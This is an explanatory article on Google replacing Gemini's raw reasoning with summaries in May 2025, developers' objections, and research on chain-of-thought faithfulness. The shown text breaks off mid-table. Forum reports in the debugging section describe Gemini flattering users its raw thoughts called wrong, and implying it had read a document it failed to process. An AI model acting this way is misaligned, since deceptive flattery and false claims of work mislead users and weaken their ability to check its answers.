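# Google Gemini's change from raw thoughts to thought summaries, and the developers' objections

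## How Google showed Gemini's thoughts and then replaced them with summaries

Gemini is Google's family of large language models. Since December 2024 it has included reasoning models, which Google calls "thinking" models. These write intermediate text before giving a final answer. For several months developers could read this text in full, at first in two Google products and later in only one. On 20 May 2025 Google replaced it with summaries, and many developers objected.

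Researchers call the text a model writes between the prompt and its answer a chain of thought. It often contains a plan, a first attempt, a check and a fresh start. Google calls Gemini's full, unedited chain of thought "raw thoughts". A second model condenses the raw thoughts into a thought summary, which users see instead.

To see how raw thoughts and summaries differ, suppose someone asks when a meeting ends if it starts at 9:40 and lasts 95 minutes, with a 15-minute break.

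| Kind of text | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Raw thoughts | Start 9:40, add 95 minutes. 10:40, then 35 more, so 11:15. Wait, the break. Is it inside the 95 minutes or on top? On top would make it 11:30. "Lasts 95 minutes, with a break" sounds like the break is included. Not certain. Go with 11:15 and keep the reply short. |
| Thought summary | **Calculating the end time.** I added the meeting's length to its start time, took the break into account and arrived at 11:15. |
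| Answer | The meeting ends at 11:15. |

If the person meant the break to be extra time, the answer is fifteen minutes short, and only the raw thoughts show why. Real raw thoughts are much longer than this. In a sample from *Thinking*, a Google documentation page for its cloud customers, Gemini solved x² + 4x + 4 = 0. The raw thoughts used 886 of the 1,525 tokens in the whole exchange (a token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one).

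People can use Gemini in several ways. The Gemini app is the chatbot for the general public. Google AI Studio is a website where developers try out models and prompts by hand, and Google (2025) recommends it as the quickest way to evaluate models before building with them. The Gemini API lets a developer's own program send requests and receive answers. In AI Studio a person reads one response at a time, whereas a program that receives thoughts through the API can store and search thousands of them. Most of the confusion about May 2025 arises because Google decides separately what each product shows.

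### Visible thoughts, then thoughts in AI Studio only

Google released its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December 2024. In its API changelog, Google described a model that "lets you see the model's thought process while it generates a response". Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced a model that "explicitly shows its thoughts", as 9to5Google (2024) reported that day. The visible thoughts were a selling point, and the technology site Maginative's report on the launch contrasted them with the hidden chain of thought in OpenAI's competing model, o1.

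Developers could get the thoughts both in AI Studio and through the API. According to Google's launch documentation, a standard response had two parts, the thoughts and the answer. A field named `thought` marked the first part so that a program could tell them apart. Google's main caution to developers was that the thoughts could be "quite verbose" and that they should consider how much to pass on to their own customers.

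In January 2025 Google made the thoughts optional. Google's revised documentation, *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, said the API would leave them out unless a request set `include_thoughts` to true. Some people learned of this only when their programs stopped printing the thoughts. In the forum thread *Has the API changed in gemini-2.0-flash-thinking-exp-01-21*, one developer traced the problem to the new default and complained that Google had documented the setting only for Python.

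Then the setting stopped working. A developer opened the thread *Thoughts are missing (CoT not included anymore)*, where CoT means chain of thought, to report that the same request had returned thoughts the day before but no longer did. Siddharth_Deshpande (2025) posted in the thread on 31 January that 100 queries had returned no thoughts. The thoughts therefore disappeared on 31 January or just before.

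The first Google employee to reply saw the same problem and promised to ask colleagues about it. Staff later said that the team had decided to show thoughts only in AI Studio. They confirmed that the model still reasoned in the background and said they expected the arrangement to last, but gave no reason for it. Google had confirmed the removal by 11 February, the date of the thread's last activity according to the forum's topic list, which appears beneath a post by Lukas. Google also rewrote the documentation to list this restriction among the model's limitations. The API changelog has no entry for any of this.

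In about six weeks, the API went from returning raw thoughts by default, to returning them on request, to not returning them at all. Within a few weeks of removing them from the API, Google was also promoting visible thoughts to users of the Gemini app. In February, it announced in *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app* (Google, 2025) that 2.0 Flash Thinking was coming to the app, and said that users could see the model's assumptions and trace its line of reasoning.

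Gemini 2.5 Pro followed on 25 March 2025, available in AI Studio and to paying subscribers of the app, according to Google's launch post, *Gemini 2.5*. Thinking had moved from a side experiment to Google's flagship model, where it was always on. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 2.5 Pro with chain-of-thought reasoning built-in* (2025), all later models in the 2.5 series would also reason before responding. AI Studio showed 2.5 Pro's raw thoughts, but the API still returned none.

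### What changed on 20 May 2025

In 2025, on the opening day of I/O, its yearly developer conference, Google announced thought summaries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller 2.5 Flash in a second post titled *Gemini 2.5*. It said the summaries would be available in the Gemini API and in Vertex AI, its platform for business customers, "for more transparency". The post did not mention that the summaries were replacing the raw thoughts in AI Studio. Three days later, in *Gemini API I/O updates*, Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) presented the summaries as a help in understanding and debugging responses. They mentioned the replacement in one sentence, writing that the raw chain of thought in AI Studio had "been updated with the new thought summaries".

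AI Studio users had already noticed the change. One opened the forum thread *Massive Regression* on the day of the announcement and called the change "a fundamental downgrade in functionality". A Google employee replied that summaries had launched that day in both products, and that AI Studio would now show them instead of raw thoughts.

| Period | Gemini API | Google AI Studio |
| --- | --- | --- |
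| 19 December 2024 to late January 2025 | Raw thoughts, by default and later on request | Raw thoughts |
| Late January to 20 May 2025 | No thoughts | Raw thoughts |
| From 20 May 2025 | Summaries, on request | Summaries |

Both accounts of the day were accurate, because they were about different products. Programs using the API had received no thoughts for almost four months and could now receive summaries. In AI Studio, users could still see the full text on 19 May, but on 20 May a summary replaced it. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, focused on the API in a long reply in *Massive Regression*. He wrote that raw thoughts had been off there for some time, so summaries brought developers closer to following the model's reasoning programmatically and at scale. That is a fair comparison with the spring of 2025, but developers who used the API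 in December 2024 had received more than summaries.

Developers could get Gemini's thoughts through the API before Google removed them. Google's launch documentation included sample code that picked the thoughts out of an API response, and a DeepLearning.AI news digest, *Google adds Thinking Mode to Flash 2.0*, reported in December 2024 that they were available through API calls. Kilpatrick also wrote of the time when "we removed it from the API". Google gave developers access to summaries in May 2025. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Google meant these as a first step towards programmatic access to reasoning traces, which "wasn't previously possible". That is true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released after the removal, but not of Gemini as a whole.

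### How a summary reaches the developer

The model first writes its thoughts in full. Developers can influence how much it writes by setting a "thinking budget" in tokens for the 2.5 series, or a "thinking level" such as low or high for Gemini 3 and later. Google specifies in its current guide that these controls apply to the raw thoughts, not the summary. A short summary may therefore summarize a very long chain of thought, and Google bills for all the raw thoughts.

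A second model then condenses the raw thoughts and arranges them under headings. Some forum users suspected that this step had made Gemini's answers worse. Kilpatrick replied that the summary was "purely cosmetic" because Google produces it after the fact and the model still reasons with its full thoughts on every query. If he is right, a poor summary can mislead readers about an answer without changing it.

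The API sends a summary only to developers who set `include_thoughts` to true, the same setting that returned raw thoughts in January 2025. The summary also arrives in a part of the response with the same `thought` marker. When developers complained in the thread *Gemini Thinking 1-21 No Longer Returning Thoughts (API)* that the setting had no effect, a Google employee recommended using it with a newer model. Code from January could therefore run again with little more than a new model name, but it would print a second model's summary instead of the original thoughts. Google chose a plainer name, `thinking_summaries`, for the setting in the Interactions API, a newer interface that it launched in December 2025. That name appears in *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese edition of Google's guide.

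A program that streams the response, receiving it piece by piece, gets partial summaries while the model is still working. Otherwise, it gets one summary at the end. The model sometimes answers without thinking first, so Google warns developers that their programs must handle responses without thoughts.

Summaries are for people to read and can't carry the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The API needs some way to do this because it treats each request independently. The difficulty is greatest when the model uses an outside tool, because it has to stop partway through a task and wait for a result that arrives in a new request. Google's solution is the thought signature, an encrypted record of the reasoning that a developer can send back but cannot read.

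Google's *Thought signatures* works through a case in which a user wants Gemini to check a flight and, if it is late, book a taxi for two hours before departure:

1. Gemini replies with a request to look up the flight, and a signature comes attached.
2. The developer's program looks up the flight and finds that it is late and will leave at noon. It sends this result back along with Gemini's earlier request and the signature, unchanged.
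3. Gemini picks up its reasoning from there and asks for a taxi at 10 a.m. This request carries a second signature.
4. The program books the taxi and returns the confirmation with both signatures.

Google compares the signature to a "save state", like a saved position in a video game. Gemini 3 models return an error if a required signature is missing. Google's software libraries handle the exchange automatically, so many developers never deal with signatures directly. In his forum reply, Kilpatrick mentioned signatures as a recent addition for people who had been using the thoughts in work with tools. Signatures let the model continue its earlier reasoning, but they don't help a developer find out why Gemini chose 10 a.m.

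### What a summary keeps and what it can drop

Google says a summary keeps the key details of the raw thoughts and a record of the model's actions, such as its use of tools. On an easy problem, the summary can be detailed. The documentation sample with the quadratic equation includes a thought summary several paragraphs long, written in the first person under a bold heading. It covers the choice of method, a failed attempt in which the numbers 1 and 4 add up to 5 instead of the required 4, two further methods, and a final check of the answer. The sample doesn't include the raw thoughts, so a reader cannot measure how much the second model left out.

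A summary has to leave something out, and the second model chooses what to omit without knowing what the developer is looking for. It can easily drop a passing doubt, or an assumption that the first model adopts early and never revisits. In the invented example, the summary mentions the break but omits that it could be counted in two ways and that the first model chose one without being sure. Google's staff acknowledged a weakness of this kind soon after the launch. They wrote in *Massive Regression* that the summaries, in their current state, lacked the depth and nuance that developers needed, especially for debugging prompts and "validating Gemini's assumptions".

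## Why developers wanted the raw thoughts

*Massive Regression* became the main place to object to the change. It drew 105 replies and 9,443 views, according to the related topics listed below PriNova's post in *Any news about the missing “thinking” part in the API @Logan_Kilpatrick*. TechIssuesToday quoted a Reddit user who found the summaries clean but felt that "we lost the 'mind' of the model". One developer wrote in *Massive Regression* that they had read the reactions on the forum and on X and found no one who called the summaries helpful.

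The posters were self-selected, since someone who never opened the thoughts panel had no reason to write. The 105 replies also include several by Google staff and some by people who posted more than once. The thread is good evidence that developers used the raw thoughts for real work, because many of them described the work, but it provides little evidence of how common such uses were. It also contains few measurements. One user wrote that a useful answer now took up to five minutes instead of seconds, and another wrote that sorting out misunderstandings used far more tokens than before, but both were estimates without logs.

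### Finding out what went wrong

Developers mostly used the raw thoughts for debugging. Gemini often starts its thoughts by breaking the request down, and an experienced developer pointed out in *Massive Regression* that a misunderstanding can show up in that first paragraph. Suppose a developer asks for a script that removes duplicate customers from a database, and Gemini starts by treating two customers with the same name as duplicates. If the developer can read the raw thoughts, they can stop the run after a few seconds, add "same email address" to the prompt and start again. Otherwise they have to wait for the script, and may not spot the error until the script has deleted a real customer. The posters' complaint was about subtle misreadings, since a partial summary might still show an obvious one.

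The prompt was often at fault. One user wrote in *Massive Regression* that the thoughts "extremely often" contained wrong assumptions that the prompt should have ruled out, sometimes because the user had forgotten to include crucial context. The problem often wasn't visible in the final answer. In the invented meeting example, the developer could have seen from the raw thoughts that the prompt needed to specify whether the 95 minutes included the break.

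In a more worrying example on the same page of the thread, a user had several times learned from the thoughts that Gemini had failed to process a document, although the final answer then implied that it had found the material there. If such an answer described a contract's termination clause, the reader would reasonably believe that Gemini had read the clause. Researchers disagree about how faithfully a chain of thought reflects what produced an answer, but that matters little here, because a developer who sees a possible failure in the thoughts can check by uploading the file again and asking for a quotation.

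Other users valued the thoughts because they were blunter than the answers. One described reading thoughts like "The user is clearly wrong here, but it's better to remain polite", followed by an answer full of praise. Another, who used Gemini to review work, wrote that the thoughts contained criticism missing from the answer. A third, in *Massive Regression*, saw reading the thoughts as a partial remedy for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. This is a strong argument for raw thoughts, because they contain information that the model left out of the answer. A summary could in principle include the criticism, but users wrote that the summaries filtered it out too.

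Some of the debugging claims are weaker than others. One user cancelled a subscription over the change. This user relied on Gemini following a long set of custom instructions and wanted to see in the thoughts that it had read them each time. But an instruction can appear in the thoughts and still not be followed, so the answer is a better test of whether Gemini complied.

### Agents, production systems and learning

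Errors are harder to trace in an agent, a model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps, because a bad choice at the second step may not cause trouble until the tenth. One developer wrote that the raw thoughts had "helped enormously" in tuning agents, a remark VentureBeat also reported.

A case from June 2025 shows how hard this is to do with summaries. In the forum thread *Thinking with multi-turn conversation*, a developer described an automated system in which Gemini translated code from Angular to React, two toolkits for building web pages. The developer had turned on summaries to follow the work, but after every tool call the new summary read as though Gemini were analysing the task from scratch. The developer couldn't tell whether Gemini had lost its earlier reasoning or the summaries only made it look that way, and had to ask. Someone eventually replied that the API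 handled each tool call separately, which was why the model seemed to start over.

The most detailed business case in *Massive Regression* came from a developer whose applications were in production and growing quickly. The team had used Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 for hard tasks, switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 because it performed better overall, and now planned to switch back. The developer wrote that reading the reasoning had led to an "enormous" number of prompt improvements and bug fixes, and that working without it was "like developing with a blindfold on". The team would keep Gemini for tasks that needed no reasoning and for those that Sonnet couldn't manage. For the latter, it would turn thinking off and prompt Gemini to reason in its visible answer.

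By the developer's own account, the team would be giving up the stronger model. This is still only a plan, and the developer gave no figures for the bugs found or the time saved. The workaround also has a drawback, because reasoning that a prompt asks for differs from the reasoning a model learns in training. The developer clearly regarded it as a last resort.

Some people wanted the thoughts for their own sake. One programmer read them as they streamed in, which improved their understanding of the codebase. Another learned to program by following the reasoning while Gemini wrote the code. A third compared the thoughts to "a mini-tutorial in structured thinking", and a fourth wrote that for brainstorming they were often more helpful than the answer itself. Speed also mattered. The user who complained of five-minute waits often asked for 200 candidates, a rating of each and a top ten, and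 before the change had received something useful within seconds.

### Complaints about the summaries

In its documentation, Google tells developers to analyse thought summaries "to understand failures and improve prompts". The posters had been using raw thoughts for the same purpose, and many found the summaries too generic for it. In *Massive Regression*, one developer wrote that the summaries amounted to "I am thinking…", and another user complained that the same paragraph often appeared two or three times in a row, word for word. A user who held conversations in Chinese reported that the thinking often disappeared entirely.

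The summaries could also have an odd tone. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, Davey described asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for the capital of France as a routine test and getting a summary that included "Seriously? That's basic geography." One forum member tried the prompt and didn't get the same result, but another had occasionally seen such summaries and said the raw thoughts never read like that. If so, the summarizing model was adding an attitude that wasn't in the raw thoughts. Davey asked who the summaries were for, since a company could hardly show them to its customers and they were of little use for debugging.

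A more serious charge is that the summaries misreport the reasoning. One user wrote in *Massive Regression* that they were "often just plain wrong" because the second model misunderstood what it was condensing. The user said the summaries could mislead and had decided to ignore them. The charge is plausible, since language models make mistakes when they summarize, but it is hard to prove without the raw thoughts. When a summary doesn't fit the answer, a user can't tell whether the second model misreported the reasoning or the first model gave an answer that didn't follow from it.

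Uncertainty about a summary's accuracy makes debugging harder, even when the summary is right. In July 2025 a user explained in *Improving Clarity with 'Quote Important Thought'* that once a summary had changed the wording, there was no way to know whether it was right or whether Gemini had skipped an instruction. A developer who finds a strange step in a summary has to investigate both the model that reasoned and the model that summarized, whereas raw thoughts involve only the first. The developer has no control over the summarizing model.

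### Paying for text that developers cannot read

Google bills for the full raw thoughts, which developers cannot read. Google's *Gemini thinking* includes a sample puzzle about which of three people lives in which of three houses. The answer takes 171 tokens and the thoughts take 297, so the thoughts make up about 63% of the 468 output tokens billed.

Real workloads can be much more lopsided. In *thinkingLevel* (2026), a developer published token counts from two days of a batch job that ran Gemini 3.5 Flash at the "low" thinking level.

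| Case | Answer tokens | Thinking tokens | Thinking as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's sample puzzle | 171 | 297 | 63% |
| Batch job, 391 requests | 50,748 | 2,694,099 | 98% |
| One request from the batch job | 0 | 63,853 | 100% |

The request in the last row asked for a single web address, and Gemini used 63,853 thinking tokens without returning an answer. Most requests in the job were normal, but 40 of the 391 used about 90% of the thinking tokens. A second user saw similar jumps on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where one prompt used 62,915 thinking tokens at the low setting and 1,203 at medium. People reported these extreme cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show what a typical bill would be.

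The complaint in *Massive Regression* was about accountability, because a customer "can no longer verify the token count of billing". Google still reports the number of thinking tokens, and hiding the text doesn't make a request more expensive, so a developer can still decide whether the answers are worth the total price. But with the raw text, a developer could count the tokens independently. The owner of the batch job could also have looked at what filled those 63,853 tokens, and perhaps seen whether Gemini was repeating itself or had got stuck on the web search. Instead, the developer had to ask Google whether this was a known failure.

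### Did the answers get worse?

Several posters claimed that Gemini's answers had gotten worse along with the display. Kilpatrick's reply in *Massive Regression* that the change was "purely cosmetic" is convincing about the model's performance on a single request, because a summary of finished reasoning has no obvious way to change that reasoning.

Even if the change was "cosmetic" for the model, it affected the people using it, and most of the thread was about those effects. A developer who used to catch a misreading after ten seconds and now catches it after three rounds of corrections gets worse results from an equally good model. The change also affected people who had written instructions to shape the thoughts themselves, one of whom argued in *Massive Regression* that it had made such instructions pointless. If Kilpatrick is right, the instructions still have whatever effect they had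 before, but the people who wrote them can't see it and so can't improve them.

Worse answers could also have come from a change of model. Two weeks before the summaries arrived, Google had replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, known as 03-25, with a version known as 05-06. One developer reported in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* that requests for 03-25 came back with answers from 05-06, and Techzine reported a developer's complaint that existing prompts and evaluations were no longer reliable as a result. Kilpatrick acknowledged "lots of reports" that 05-06 had become worse at certain tasks. Any difference between Gemini's answers in April and late May could therefore have come from the new model or from the switch to summaries. Separating the two would have required running the same prompts on 05-06 before and after 20 May, but the posters relied on their impressions.

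The new version and the removal of raw thoughts may each have made the other feel worse. A user in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* found that the new version followed instructions better, but the user missed the March version's critical, honest feedback. If the answers had become more flattering, the blunt raw thoughts would have become more useful, and Google removed them two weeks later.

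Kilpatrick's reply least answers the objection of one user in *Massive Regression*, who had been splitting tasks into two prompts. The second prompt relied on information that Gemini had worked out in its thoughts during the first. After the change, this user wrote, Gemini no longer had the exact information because the summary left it out. Kilpatrick's point was that the model uses its full thoughts "for all queries", but this concerns the thoughts it writes for the current request and doesn't establish whether it could see those from the previous one.

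The evidence is mixed on whether the model could use its earlier thoughts. Google's documentation, as a user quoted it in *Does deleting the "Thinking" block in Google AI Studio affect the next*, said that the model had no access to thoughts from earlier turns. If so, it could never have used them to answer the second prompt. Another user replied that deleting old thoughts in AI Studio did change the answers, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. This is weak evidence, because Gemini can answer the same prompt differently each time. An experienced developer in *Massive Regression* had also described deciding which old thoughts to keep in a conversation and which to clear, which would make sense only if AI Studio sent them back to the model. If it did, replacing them with summaries would have removed information from the second prompt, and the change would have been more than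 cosmetic for this user.

Google later added a way to carry reasoning from one turn to the next. According to Google, models from Gemini 3.5 Flash onwards use their reasoning from all previous turns if the developer sends back the encrypted thought signatures. A two-step prompt can now build on earlier thoughts, although the developer cannot read them.

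## Google's reasons for summaries and its answers to the complaints

Google's staff replied to the developers several times in *Massive Regression*. They agreed with much of the criticism and made a few promises, but they didn't explain why Google had to remove the raw thoughts from AI Studio.

### What Google conceded and what it promised

On launch day, the employee who confirmed the change in *Massive Regression* asked users to describe their use cases for raw thoughts. This annoyed people, and one developer replied that Google had taken the thoughts away and was now soliciting "pleading and groveling". Users described their work anyway. Staff soon accepted that the summaries were too shallow for debugging, and in the same message asked how to improve them and which aspects of the raw thoughts had been most useful. This suggests that Google planned to improve the summaries rather than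 bring back the raw thoughts.

A product manager for the Gemini API then made the firmest commitments, in *Massive Regression*. The manager admitted that staff had sometimes been slow to respond, and wrote that Google had learned to give developers enough warning before changing a model. The manager promised early notice "if we are switching anything". Google would also soon release finished versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash and publish guidelines on how far developers can rely on a model name to keep giving them the same model (endpoint stability).

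These promises addressed a real grievance, since Google had replaced the March version of 2.5 Pro and then the raw thoughts within two weeks. But they wouldn't restore the raw thoughts. On that subject, the manager wrote only that product teams sometimes have to "weigh a lot of pros and cons", without listing any, and asked developers to help find the right amount of detail for the summaries. One user read this as a polite refusal.

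Kilpatrick's long reply came later, at least eleven days after the change. It appears in *Massive Regression* a few places below a post dated 31 May 2025. He conceded more than his colleagues had. He said that the value of raw thoughts was "clear", that some use cases required them, and that it seemed reasonable to want them in the API as well. He wrote that restoring them in AI Studio "is something we can explore".

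He gave no date in that last remark and didn't even commit Google to looking into the matter, so TechIssuesToday was wrong to add "he promised" when it quoted him. The table sorts the main statements by how firmly they committed Google.

| Subject | What Google's staff wrote | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw thoughts | Some uses require them | Conceded |
| Summaries | Too shallow for debugging prompts | Conceded |
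| Changes to models | Developers will get early notice | Promised |
| Endpoint stability | Google will publish guidelines | Promised |
| Better summaries | Google will keep working on them | Promised, without details |
| Raw thoughts in AI Studio | "something we can explore" | Possible |
| Raw thoughts in all AI systems | Kilpatrick could "easily imagine" that they become a critical requirement | Possible, in the long term |

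The difference mattered to people deciding whether to wait. Before Kilpatrick replied, one user had asked in *Massive Regression* to be told directly if the thoughts were never coming back, so they could give up on Gemini and run a model locally. Kilpatrick's reply was friendlier than a refusal but no more useful for that decision.

### The case for summaries as a better product

Kilpatrick's argument is strongest for the Gemini app. He wrote in *Massive Regression* that Google was building the app as a universal assistant and that only a "very small" percentage of people read the thoughts there or ever would. He argued that summaries therefore made the product better, especially as models did more work in a single pass. He gave no figure, but the claim is plausible, since someone who asks for a dinner recipe has little use for several pages of the model's reasoning.

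Raw thoughts can also be hard to read. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, said in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* that most users "can't make out anything" in the amount of text these models produce. He gave the example of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He thought users would probably find summaries easier to understand, but he questioned how well they reflect what the model did.

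Summaries also gave API users something to process at scale. Suppose a company has Gemini sort 20,000 customer emails every night. Nobody can read 20,000 chains of thought, but a program can search the summaries for mentions of a missing attachment and pass those emails to a person. Raw thoughts would allow the same search and probably catch more cases, but the API had returned no thoughts since January, so the summaries were a gain for its users. Even a critic in *Massive Regression* called this use of summaries "clever". The critic blamed the trouble on miscommunication and thought developers would happily have helped improve the summaries if Google had introduced them as an option.

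AI Studio's users are developers who already had the full text. The low readership in the app is therefore weak evidence about them, and summaries in the API gave them nothing they couldn't already read in more detail. Kilpatrick wrote that the developer use case "makes perfect sense" and was the reason Google had left raw thoughts in AI Studio when it removed them from the API. A user in *Massive Regression* then asked why Google had now removed them from AI Studio too, and why it didn't put them back.

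Kilpatrick's reply doesn't answer that. Saving money is an unlikely reason, because the second model that writes the summaries adds expense. Reducing clutter isn't a convincing reason either, since AI Studio users who didn't want to read the thoughts could leave the panel closed. The product case for summaries is good for the app and reasonable for the API, but it doesn't justify the change developers complained about.

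### Distillation as a possible motive

Many users thought they knew Google's unstated reason. Early in the thread *Massive Regression*, one suggested that Google wanted to stop competitors from using the thoughts to distill Gemini. To distill it, a competitor could send Gemini thousands of problems, store its output and train a weaker model to produce the same text.

Raw thoughts are especially valuable for distillation. A competitor that collects them along with the answers can train its model on examples of how to choose a method, notice a mistake and start again, rather than only on the final answer to a maths problem. Kambhampati made the same point to VentureBeat, which called the hidden thoughts a "competitive moat".

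Google removed the thoughts first from the API, where they are easiest to collect in bulk, and later from AI Studio. This order fits the distillation explanation, but it fits Kilpatrick's account equally well, because he said that Google had kept the thoughts in AI Studio for developers. Neither he nor his colleagues mentioned distillation in their replies. TechIssuesToday noticed that users were talking about competitors while Kilpatrick talked about user experience and the API.

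Google promised to improve the summaries, but if its motive was to prevent distillation, it would have a reason to stop at about the point where they became as useful as the raw thoughts. A user raised this problem with the product manager in *Massive Regression*, asking how Google could give developers detailed information without giving competitors the same information.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* publicly described attempts to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google's security researchers identified more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign. The prompts covered so many kinds of tasks that the researchers suspected an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

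According to the group, Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and "lowered the risk", which doesn't mean that the attackers got nothing. The group traced extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, but didn't name any. It had seen no direct attacks on Google's most advanced models by the government-backed hackers it tracks. Google treats unauthorised distillation of Gemini as theft of intellectual property and a breach of its terms of service, although distillation is a common technique and Google Cloud offers customers a way to do it.

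The report is good evidence that outsiders want Gemini's raw thoughts and that Google wants to keep them private. It is weaker evidence about the May 2025 decision, because Google published it almost nine months later and it describes attacks on a system that already hid the thoughts. It doesn't show what Google's managers knew when they changed AI Studio, or which considerations mattered most to them.

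Distillation still seems the most likely main reason, because it explains why Google would take the thoughts away from developers whose needs it understood. Google may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment, since users had seen Gemini call them wrong in its raw thoughts and then praise them. Kambhampati offered a similar "cynical explanation" for OpenAI's decision to hide the thoughts of its o1 and o3 models, suggesting the company had realised people would notice how incoherent the thoughts were.

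### The compromises that users proposed

The most popular proposal was an optional switch, which several people suggested in *Massive Regression*. A later poster wanted a choice of the full thoughts, a summary or nothing. A switch would have fully met the product case for summaries, because anyone who found the raw text confusing could have left it off. But it would not have prevented distillation, since a competitor would have turned it on. Google never explained in its replies why it couldn't offer a switch, which is another reason to doubt that readability was its only motive.

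Other users accepted that Google might need to protect its model, and looked for a way to do so without hurting developers. One proposed in *Massive Regression* that Google show raw thoughts in AI Studio and the Gemini app but limit the API to summaries, perhaps with a small daily allowance of raw thoughts. For AI Studio, this was close to the arrangement Google had just ended. If Google's motive was to prevent distillation, it had presumably decided that keeping raw thoughts out of the API wasn't enough.

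The same user's newer suggestions were that Google could detect abuse automatically, restrict raw thoughts to accounts with billing set up, or ask developers for identification. The user didn't expect developers to mind showing it.

These ideas have a sound basis, because a competitor needs far more chains of thought than a developer does. A developer debugging a prompt may read a few dozen in a day, while a competitor copying a model's general reasoning ability probably needs many thousands. If Google allowed each account 200 a day, one account would need 500 days to collect 100,000, the scale of the campaign that Google described in 2026.

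A limit alone would be easy to get around, though, because 500 accounts could collect the same number in one day. Google would also have to make it hard for one person to open hundreds of accounts, and billing and identity checks would help. A competitor interested in one narrow skill might need far fewer examples and could stay below the limit. Together, the limit and the checks would make copying slower and more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

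Limiting quantity still looks like the best of the proposals. Google's own plan was to find the right amount of detail for the summaries, but competitors can see any detail it adds for developers. Limits on quantity would mostly affect the people Google is worried about. They would also cause honest developers some inconvenience, make more work for Google, and leave some risk. Google may have considered such a scheme and judged the risk too high, but its staff didn't discuss one in the thread.

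### What other companies show

OpenAI has used identity checks to control access to reasoning summaries. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone describing the position "internally" told developers that their organisation had to be verified before they could receive summaries. The full reasoning isn't available through the API even to verified organisations. In its November 2026 documentation, OpenAI describes reasoning tokens as "not visible via the API", although it bills for them. Developers can send encrypted reasoning back to the model, much as they do with Gemini's thought signatures.

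Like Google, Anthropic now gives developers summaries instead of raw reasoning. The developer who planned to go back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 for its visible reasoning couldn't get the same from Anthropic's current models. Anthropic says in its November 2026 documentation that what developers see is "never the raw chain of thought". A separate model writes the summaries, and the newer Claude models leave them out unless a developer asks for them. Anthropic says that summarizing prevents misuse. Several of its models may also refuse if asked to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer.

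Anthropic may provide the full text to some customers. A user wrote in *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking* that it does so under an enterprise agreement, but this is a second-hand report of Anthropic's terms. If the report is correct, Anthropic has adopted something like the forum users' proposal, since a company has to identify itself to sign a contract.

DeepSeek, by contrast, returns the chain of thought through its API, in a separate field next to the answer, according to its 2026 documentation. In an older version of its guide, DeepSeek even invited users to "view, display, and distill it". The company has less to protect because it publishes models such as R1, and anyone who runs one themselves can read everything it writes.

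Developers who need the full text of a model's reasoning can therefore still get it, but not from Google or through OpenAI's or Anthropic's standard APIs. In *Massive Regression*, one user already found R1 more valuable than Gemini without its thoughts, while another warned that leaving Gemini meant accepting a weaker model.

### Where Google stood in late 2026

In May 2026, a year after the dispute, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI, complained on X that the Gemini app now hid its thinking behind a three-dot menu (Blockchain.News, *Gemini Transparency Change Sparks Usability Concerns*, 2026). According to the article, he found that the summaries gave little idea of whether Gemini had searched the web or checked its results, and he thought this limited trust in the app for serious work.

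The product argument for summaries has a problem even where it is most convincing. Most people may never open the menu, but someone who relies on the app for a medical or legal question has good reason to want to know whether Gemini looked anything up. A short summary could include that without showing raw thoughts.

By October 2026, Google had added Gemini 4 Argon to the list of models in its guide to thinking, but developers' access to the models' thoughts had changed little since May 2025. The API still returned only optional summaries and encrypted signatures. Google describes two settings for the summaries, "auto" and "none", and neither returns the raw thoughts.

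The newer Interactions API makes long tasks somewhat easier to follow. It lists the thinking steps in order, alongside the model's requests to use tools, so a developer can see when Gemini stopped to think. It does not include the raw thoughts. Kilpatrick had predicted that this kind of tracing would become more important as models did more of their work while reasoning, and that raw thoughts might become essential for it.

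## How far raw thoughts or summaries can be trusted

Google's staff and the developers disagreed about who should see the raw thoughts, but both sides treated them as a record of how Gemini reaches its answers. Subbarao Kambhampati, the Arizona State University professor, doubts that they are such a record. In *Position* (2025), he, Valmeekam and colleagues accept that models often do better when they write intermediate text first, but deny that this makes the text an explanation. They argue that calling it "thoughts" or "reasoning" encourages people to trust answers more than they should.

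Their argument starts with how reasoning models are trained. Typically, a model writes intermediate text and an answer, a program checks only the answer, and training makes outputs that end in correct answers more likely. A muddled passage therefore gets the same reward as a sound one if the answer is right. The text resembles a person working through a problem because the model learned from human writing. When DeepSeek's R1 writes "aha", the only certain change is that the model has one more word to build on, though a reader may picture a sudden insight.

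Kambhampati and his colleagues argue that users can't count on the text being meaningful, though it sometimes may be. They want trust to come from checking the answer itself. They make an exception for requests to outside tools, such as a flight lookup, because the program that receives them has to be able to process them.

### Text that helps without explaining

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested whether intermediate text has to make sense in order to help. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Mazes suit this question because A*, a standard search method, solves them in steps that a program can check.

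The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes and their correct paths. A second model also received the A* search steps for each maze. For a third, they swapped the steps between mazes, so each correct path came with steps from an unrelated maze. They then tested each model on 1,000 new mazes of the same type.

| Training material | New mazes solved | Solved mazes with valid search steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
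| Correct paths only | 10.0% | No steps written |
| Correct paths and matching steps | 79.9% | 97.7% |
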